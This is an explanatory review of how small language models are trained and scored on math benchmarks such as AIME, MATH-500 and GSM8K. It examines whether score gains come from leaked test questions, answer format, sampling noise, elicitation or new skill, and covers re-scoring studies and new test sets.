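# Do Higher Math Scores in Small Language Models Show Real Ability or Fitting to the Test?

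## What a small model's math score measures and what can raise it

Small language models have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (2B to 8B), the numbers that training adjusts. Many run on a single consumer graphics card. Developers often compare them on mathematics tests because a program can easily check a numerical answer. Scores on these tests have risen steeply. Qwen 2.5 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, scored 13.4% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, released in 2025 with an eighth of the parameters, scored 81.3% (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *VibeThinker-3B*).

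Researchers disagree about what such a rise shows. Xu and colleagues argue that reasoning toward a checkable answer needs few parameters, so a well-trained small model can match far larger ones at it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, suspect that scores are rising partly because the training data contains material equivalent to the test questions, which ordinary filters fail to remove. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that counting correct answers is not enough to determine how a model reached them. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a ten-point gain can have several causes at once, in proportions that differ between models.

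### From raw text to a test score

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Ettinger and colleagues document the whole training sequence for Olmo 3, an open family of 7B and 32B models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in this mix to prepare the models for later stages. The 7B model then trained on another 50 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The result of these stages is called the base model.

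A base model may therefore have been trained on a lot of mathematics before anyone fine-tunes it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates the effect with a 1.3B model, just below the small range. Further training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, from 2.9% to 20.5% without any fine-tuning.

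Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer trains the model to reproduce written solutions to problems; DeepSeek used 776,000 such examples for its 7B model. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, this is called distillation. Some developers, including the Olmo team, add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces its own attempts without being shown written solutions, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes attempts that reach the correct answer more likely.

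Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. With k correct attempts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.43 here. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

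GRPO can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces some of the time. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on a collection of 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates. Over thousands of problems, GRPO might build new ability, since what the model learns on one problem can help with another, or it might only make existing ability more reliable.

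### Six tests, from school problems to olympiads

Six tests recur in reports on small models. In rough order of difficulty they are:

| Test | Level | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | One number |
| MATH-500 | High-school competition problems, a selection from the larger MATH set | 500 | Number or expression |
| AMC | American Mathematics Competitions, the round before AIME | Usually 40, from the 2023 papers | One number; the test version drops the multiple-choice options |
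| AIME | Second round of the same US series | 30 a year | Whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HMMT | Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament | 30 per contest, in February and November | Number or exact expression |
| IMO-AnswerBench | National and international olympiads | 400 | Short answer in any form |

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced IMO-AnswerBench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They chose 100 problems each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and altered them to make memorized answers less useful. A language model grades the answers because they take many forms. All six tests score only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a complete argument.

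The easier tests no longer separate good models. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that top scores sit close to the maximum. AIME has gone the same way for the largest models: *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three with hundreds of billions of parameters at 97% to 99% on the 2026 edition. The MathArena team has since retired all its competition tests over saturation and contamination, as Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Small models, however, still spread widely over the harder tests. The scores below, in percent, come from Xu and colleagues:

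| Model | Size | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 36.7 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 4B | 66.5 | 57.7 | 35.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 81.3 | 79.0 | 55.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 79.8 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | 67.9 | 69.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 7B | 70.2 | 76.0 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
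| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7B | 78.2 | 80.2 | 63.5 | 60.6 |

VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues' own model, scores 94.3 on AIME 2026, well above all of these. Xu and colleagues took the rival scores from other developers' reports and public leaderboards instead of running every model under one protocol, so gaps of a few points mean little. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives nearly the same figure for Qwen3.5-4B, 74.0 on HMMT February 2025, and 76.8 on HMMT November 2025. Balunovic and colleagues put the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on HMMT 2025.

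### Six reasons why a score can rise

A score rises most easily when the test questions are in the training data. This happens easily because contest problems and their solutions are on public websites. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports that 53 of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 overlapped with the training data of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After cleaning, only two of the thirty problems from 2022 and four of the thirty from 2023 remained. Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when a developer uses test scores to choose training settings or the final version of a model. This is less visible, but it fits the model to the test even without training on the questions.

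Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data leaves similar questions behind. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. Training on duplicates of some questions can also raise the score on other questions in the same test. They call this shallow generalization if the gain does not extend to related tests. Even when a contest is new, similar problems may already be online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem online, though most were easy and did not affect the overall results.

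Answer format can change a model's score by many points. Graders usually look for the final answer inside a marked box, so a base model may find the right number but get no credit because it never boxes it or runs on into another question. A strict grading program may also reject a correct answer written in a different form from the answer key. Luong and colleagues give the example of a problem whose key has a union of two intervals, where "all real numbers except -4" is equally correct. Fine-tuning on a few thousand formatted solutions fixes much of this without changing the model's mathematical ability. Ettinger and colleagues warn that correcting the prompt template can raise a score more than reinforcement learning does. If the base model is badly prompted, its starting score is too low, and any training method looks effective by comparison.

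Some gains are noise. One question is worth less than a tenth of a point on GSM8K but 3.3 points on AIME, so a score from a single year's AIME has wide error bars. Xu and colleagues average 64 runs per problem on their AIME and HMMT tests, which reduces the random variation from the model's sampling but not the variation from which thirty problems the contest included.

The remaining two explanations concern the mathematics itself. Elicitation means that training makes the model more reliable at using an ability the base model already had. If the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and the trained model in seven, the single-attempt score rises a lot, but the set of problems it can solve stays the same. New problem-solving skill means that the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, no matter how many times it is sampled. Researchers tell the two apart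 with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Each explanation leads to different expectations when a model that has improved on one test goes on to others:

| Explanation | Reworded test | Newly written test of the same kind | Harder test | Another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Gain shrinks, most of all when the numbers change | No gain | No gain | No gain |
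| Look-alikes | Most of the gain stays | Gain on familiar problem types only | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Answer format | Gain stays | Gain stays if the format is the same | Smaller gain, confined to problems the base model could already solve | Gain wherever the same format applies |
| Noise | Gain vanishes or changes sign at random | As for the reworded test | As for the reworded test | As for the reworded test |
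| Elicitation | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain only on problems the base model sometimes solves | Gain possible, if training brings out a general habit such as checking steps |
| New skill | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain includes problems the base model practically never solves | Gain possible, where the subject draws on the same skill |

These expectations hold only if the other tests are free of leaked questions. A newly written test is the best way to expose leaks, but it cannot separate answer format from elicitation or new skill, since the gain should remain in all three cases. To separate them, researchers have to test the base model, either with solved examples in the prompt to fix the format or with many attempts to bring out what it can do. In the last column, a gain in chemistry after training on algebra suggests a general improvement, but the lack of a gain is weak evidence against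 one, because real skill in algebra need not help with chemistry.

*DeepSeekMath* reports gains in DeepSeek's 7B model that make some explanations for a higher score less likely but leave others open. After SFT, the model was trained with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with rewards from a trained scoring model rather than the automatic check used in current RLVR. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the five-point gain on GSM8K, which has more than a thousand questions. The score on a Chinese translation of GSM8K questions also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6%, which is evidence against memorization of the English wording. SFT had already taught the answer format, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the gains either. They could still come from practice on similar questions, better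 use of existing ability or new skill, because the training questions resembled the test questions and none of the paper's four tests was harder than MATH.

### Why "genuine or fitted" is a matter of degree

Training items can overlap with a test question to different degrees without copying it. They may share the question but not the numbers, the method but not the story, or only one of the two ideas that the solution combines. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may need several steps of real reasoning to solve another, while a model that has seen ten thousand may solve the same question by completing a familiar pattern. Spiesberger and colleagues still call such shallow gains "generalization" because they extend to questions with no duplicate in the training data. A student who works through thirty years of AIME papers improves at AIME in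 much the same way, and that improvement is generally accepted as real. It remains unclear how far such gains extend to less similar problems.

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, with traits such as personality that no instrument measures directly. They ask about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the ability, as final-answer tests leave out proof, or it can respond to something irrelevant, such as the habit of boxing answers. Comparing scores across tests offers a partial check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reasons that if two tests both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above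 average on the other, and their scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that every claim about a capability should rest on a worked-out theory of how that capability relates to others.

For judging score gains, it is enough to define a capability as success on new problems of a stated kind. A problem is new if neither it nor a close equivalent was in the training data. Stating the kind means naming the subject, the difficulty and the form of the answer, and the success rate should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Nwadike and colleagues would object that this definition ignores how the model reached its answer, and they want researchers to examine the intermediate steps as well. The objection is reasonable,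 since a model can guess a short answer or find it by trying every possibility. New problems keep a model from recalling answers but not from guessing them, so this definition will count some correct guesses as capability.

The same training can raise scores by considerably different amounts on different kinds of math questions, which a single figure for "research mathematics" would not show. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on a 35B model's answers to almost 6,000 research-level questions. Its score rose by 2.8 percentage points on final-answer questions from mathematics papers and by 10.6 points on judging whether a mathematical claim is true or false.

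Six of the seven models in the table of scores came out in 2025, so they cannot have trained on AIME 2026, although most could have trained on AIME 2025. If their 2025 scores had depended on leaked questions, their 2026 scores should have been much lower. Hunyuan-4B-Instruct did lose almost nine points, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only about two, and the other four gained between one and six. This is weak evidence about any one model, because the two exams may differ in difficulty and the scores come from mixed sources. But it makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation for most of the AIME scores in that group. Training on similar problems could still explain them, since AIME problems resemble one another from year to year.

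## Published 1.5B and 7B models scored again under one protocol

Developers of small models publish scores obtained with their own software, prompts and number of attempts. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored published models the same way. They began with nine models, to measure how much one model's score can vary. Six have 1.5B parameters, just below the small range. One of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained by DeepSeek on solutions from its much larger R1 model. Other teams made the remaining five from it with reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR, II-Thought and three versions of Open-RS. The three 7B models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, S1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B, were also trained on R1's solutions. The researchers tested each model on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

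### Chance on a 30-question exam

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model 20 times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023.

With each AIME question worth 3.3 points, swings of this size are what arithmetic predicts. If a model's true success rate is p, a single run on M questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M). At 50% on 30 questions this is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Two models that each take the exam once would need a gap of about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, if their errors are independent. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard error at 50% is only 2.2 points. (Hochlehnert and colleagues call their 15 points a standard deviation, but random sampling on 30 questions cannot produce one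 above 9.1, so the figure is more likely the gap between high and low runs.)

The 9.1 points combine the luck of the model's sampling with the luck of which questions the contest included. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p)/M = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/M + (variance of the pᵢ)/M

Averaging over n runs divides the variance between runs by n but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Its total standard error for one run is 9.1 points, so the choice of questions contributes √(9.1² − 6.3²), or 6.6 points.

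| Runs averaged | Error from the model's sampling | Error from the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

When two models are tested on the same questions, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels in the comparison. Many runs can therefore show which model did better on AIME 2024, but not whether it would also do better on the next AIME.

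Hochlehnert and colleagues found that average scores were very unstable over one or two runs and much steadier over ten. Ranking a group of models takes more runs. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models 80 times on each of four contests and measured how many runs it took for the ranking to reach its final order and stay there. The average was about 44 runs on HMMT 2025 and 27 on a Brown University contest. They also propose a way to calculate an interval around each score, but it covers a model's success rate only on the questions in the test, so it too leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were chosen.

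### Settings that move a score without changing the model

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied the settings that papers often don't report. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Top-p limits that choice to the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p.

| Setting | Range tested | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
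| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | Two programs | None for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4.5 points for S1.1-7B on AIME 2024 |

Chance probably inflates the differences in the last two rows. Even with ten runs per cluster, the best and worst of five identical clusters should differ by about four points on AIME. The software comparison used only three runs per model, so chance could explain the 4.5-point difference. The effect of temperature is harder to attribute to chance, because higher temperatures generally gave better scores on all three tests, though they also increased the variation between runs.

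Output length can matter more than any of these. A model that reaches its token limit before giving an answer is marked wrong. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did a separate re-scoring with 32 runs per problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote a median of about 16,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, against about 1,200 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some developers in Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey had capped output at 3,000 tokens, which would sharply lower R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score but barely affect Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. Tu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, which scored 21.9% on AIME 2024 with its optional thinking mode off and 72.4% with it on.

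A chat template, a fixed pattern of markers around the user's question, can raise or lower a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chat models, which expect a template, did worse without it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template. Reinforcement learning then brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to roughly the score it had without the template before this training.

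### Which published gains held up

For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned temperature and top-p for each model, used the template that suited it, and ran everything on the same type of graphics card with the same evaluation program. In this selection of their results, ± is the standard deviation across ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The first model in each group is the starting point for the others.

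| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | RL | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | RL | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 |
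| LIMR | RL | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | RL | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

When re-scored, Open-RS1 gained 0.2 points on AIME 2024 over the model it came from, with a standard error of 2.4, which is no sign of improvement. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. For the sister model Open-RS3, they reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% and Tu and colleagues 30.9%. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about five points, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At 7B, the further training that produced Light-R1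 also added little to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores, 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.0 on AIME 2025.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the AIME 2024 gains of the other 1.5B models fall within the spread of repeated runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This test is too strict because it compares averages of ten runs with the spread of single runs. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, and even they accept that gain as robust. They judge that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but its lead there is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.0. The evidence is weaker than on AIME 2024, but the lead is still more than two standard errors.

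Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already been trained on R1's outputs. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 12 to 15 points, far too much to be noise. Qwen's own chat version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored higher still at 82.9%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that ordinary instruction tuning still works better than most of these reinforcement learning methods. In their AIME 2024 results, however, the chat version scored 15.7%, below all three models trained with reinforcement learning.

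The AIME 2025 results give more reason to doubt these gains. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero's gain shrank from 7.3 points to 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the older exam. They may be right, and the older exam may also have been in Qwen2.5's training data. But the base model's score also fell, from 20.7% to 8.7%, so the 2025 questions were much harder for it and left fewer that it could solve just by working more reliably. A ten-point gain on AIME is also only three questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained 16.4 points on the 2024 exam and 15.7 on the 2025 exam, so gains from reinforcement learning do not always disappear on the newer exam.

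OpenThinker-7B, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gained about 18 points on both exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalizes better than reinforcement learning. But the models they compared differed in more than training method. OpenThinker-7B learned from a far stronger model, and its limit for prompt and output combined was 32,768 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

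Later models add evidence against the pessimistic reading. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B by applying much longer reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that Open-RS failed to improve. Tu and colleagues measured a rise from 31.2% to 45.6% on AIME 2024 and from 24.1% to 33.9% on AIME 2025. At 7B, Skywork-OR1 scored about 14 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on AIME 2025 than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from. The null result for Open-RS therefore applies to that training recipe, and larger efforts produced gains that hold under a common protocol.

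Developers often reported higher scores than Tu and colleagues measured. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues measured 38.5% for DeepScaleR, whose developers had reported 43.1%, and 66.5% for Polaris-7B, against a reported 72.6%. Nvidia's model scored higher than reported on AMC 2023, at 85.7% against 79.3%. Tu and colleagues warn that some of these gaps come from different definitions of the score, so the gaps do not measure how much developers exaggerated.

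### Starting scores that were too low

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the official score from Qwen or the score from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose team included Prabhu, but ran no new tests themselves. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than the comparison source did, and in several cases the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one.

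Two of the seven claimed especially surprising results. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training on a single problem. Independent measurements of the untrained models, in percent on MATH-500, were much higher than the papers' own:

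| Untrained model | Score in the original paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Score after RL in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 49 | 64.3 | 67.7 | About 78, with correct rewards |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 66.7 | 73.6 |

If we use Hochlehnert and colleagues' starting scores, the gain at 7B falls from 29 points to about 14 with correct rewards, and from 21 to about 6 with random ones. The gain from training on one problem falls from 38 points to 22, or to 7 if we use Tu and colleagues' starting score. These estimates are rough because the scores before and after training come from different protocols, and a better protocol might have raised the trained model's score too. Only testing both models the same way would give a reliable gain, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and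 every answer behind a score.

The two re-scorings also differ from each other, by 15 points on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but by only about a tenth of a point on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Models that have learned a consistent way of answering get nearly the same score under any careful protocol, while base models' scores vary with the protocol. A gain measured from a base model is therefore uncertain mainly because the starting score is uncertain.

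According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the other papers had similar faults. In one, the base model failed to follow GSM8K's original answer format, and it outscored the trained model once it could box its answers. Another tested the base model without solved examples in the prompt, although with examples it matched or beat the trained version. Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not fully fair to compare a trained model without examples to a base model with them, but they reply that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples that require no training. The same choice of baseline affects PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can fine-tune small models.

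In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues addressed the differing baselines. They wrote that their results held across several prompts. They also found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and that it beat the prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues too. This answers part of the criticism, since no single prompt gives the correct starting score. But it supports the rest, because changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training on random rewards did. In the paper's revised abstract of February 2026, they still report the original gains and warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect genuine capability.

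Wang and colleagues had discussed answer format from the start, in an appendix. In a later version of their abstract, they attribute all but 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained to format correction. By that estimate, correcting the format alone would raise the model's score from 36.0% to 65.0%, close to the 66.7% that Tu and colleagues measured without any training.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of format without further training. Lyu had base models and their RL-trained versions answer the same questions, then scored each stored answer with two programs. One came from public evaluation code and often looked for the answer first, or only, in a box. The other accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. Across four pairs of 7B models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the RL-trained versions beat their base models by an average of 22.5 points with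 the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's, so format accounted for 82% of the gain.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from format when scored by programs that read only the boxed answer. Both base and trained models had boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's program could find. Format therefore need not explain much of a 7B model's gain in mathematics. However, this result does not cover answers that the base model never finished, and Lyu had to leave out Qwen2.5-1.5B because nearly all of its outputs reached the token limit.

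### Proposed reporting practices and their use in 2026

These studies recommend different safeguards, each against a particular source of error:

| Source of error | Practice | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the model's sampling | At least ten runs on small tests, with the mean and standard deviation | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Small gaps between models | An interval for every score, and no winner when intervals overlap | Hariri and colleagues |
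| Unequal testing before and after training | The same number of attempts and the same settings for both models | Tu and colleagues |
| Answer format | A second scoring of the stored answers with a different program | Lyu |
| Leaked questions | A search for overlap with the training data, and at least one clean test | Tu and colleagues |
| Results that outsiders cannot check | Public model weights and individual answers | Chandak and colleagues |

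Most of this takes little compute. Lyu's second scoring runs on an ordinary processor, and running a 30-question exam ten times requires only 300 attempts. Repeating the training takes far more compute. Ten runs of one trained model show how steadily it performs, but not whether repeating the same training would produce an equally good model.

A few papers from 2026 suggest that practice is uneven. VibeThinker-3B's scores come from 64 runs, far more than the proposed minimum, but the scores of the models it is compared with did not come from the same protocol. Lyu reports confidence intervals and kept an exact copy of every scoring program. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which applies GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lists a single seed for each training run, so some of the differences between its experiments could be due to random variation between training runs.

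## Old math tests reworded or replaced with new problems

Even when every model is scored the same way, a high score may depend on having seen the questions in training. To check this, researchers write new problems of the same kind or make a perturbed benchmark by changing the numbers, story or conditions of old ones. A model may score lower on the new problems because it relied on having seen the old ones, or because the new ones are harder.

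### New school problems written to match GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on it. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team then dropped 170 of these to match the size of the answers in GSM8K.

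The two sets seem to be about equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Most small models nevertheless scored lower on GSM1k (scores in percent, drops calculated before rounding):

| Model | Size | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
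|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 6B | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 3.8B | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 2B | 18.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |

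The drop in score has a standard error of 2 points for a model that scores around 50%, so a drop of less than 4 points could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely more on the pattern within model families. Scores fell for nearly every Phi and Mistral model, but not for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

To look for memorization, the team measured how much probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models usually give higher probability to text they trained on. For a question of c characters, the measure is

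(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The link is loose. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K questions, gave it a high probability and barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

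They still conclude that even the most overfitted models can solve new problems. Phi-2 solved half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as Llama-2-70B, which has 25 times as many parameters. Two fine-tuned models also kept most of their gains on the new problems. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL outscored its base model, Mistral-7B, by 43.5 points on GSM8K and by 39.0 on GSM1k, about 90% of the gain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct outscored its base model by 25.0 points on GSM8K and by 24.2 on GSM1k, so whatever inflated Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score was mostly there before instruction tuning.

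### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each question. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored noticeably higher on the original questions than they averaged on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The researchers suspected that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training data, and hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

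Scores fell most when they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Phi-3-mini (3.8B) dropped from 85.0% to 18.0%. One such problem mentions that five of Oliver's kiwis are smaller than average, and Llama-3-8B subtracted those five from the total. This is a real weakness, but it is not evidence that the model had memorized the original question. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model that had never seen GSM8K could have learned from similar problems to use every number.

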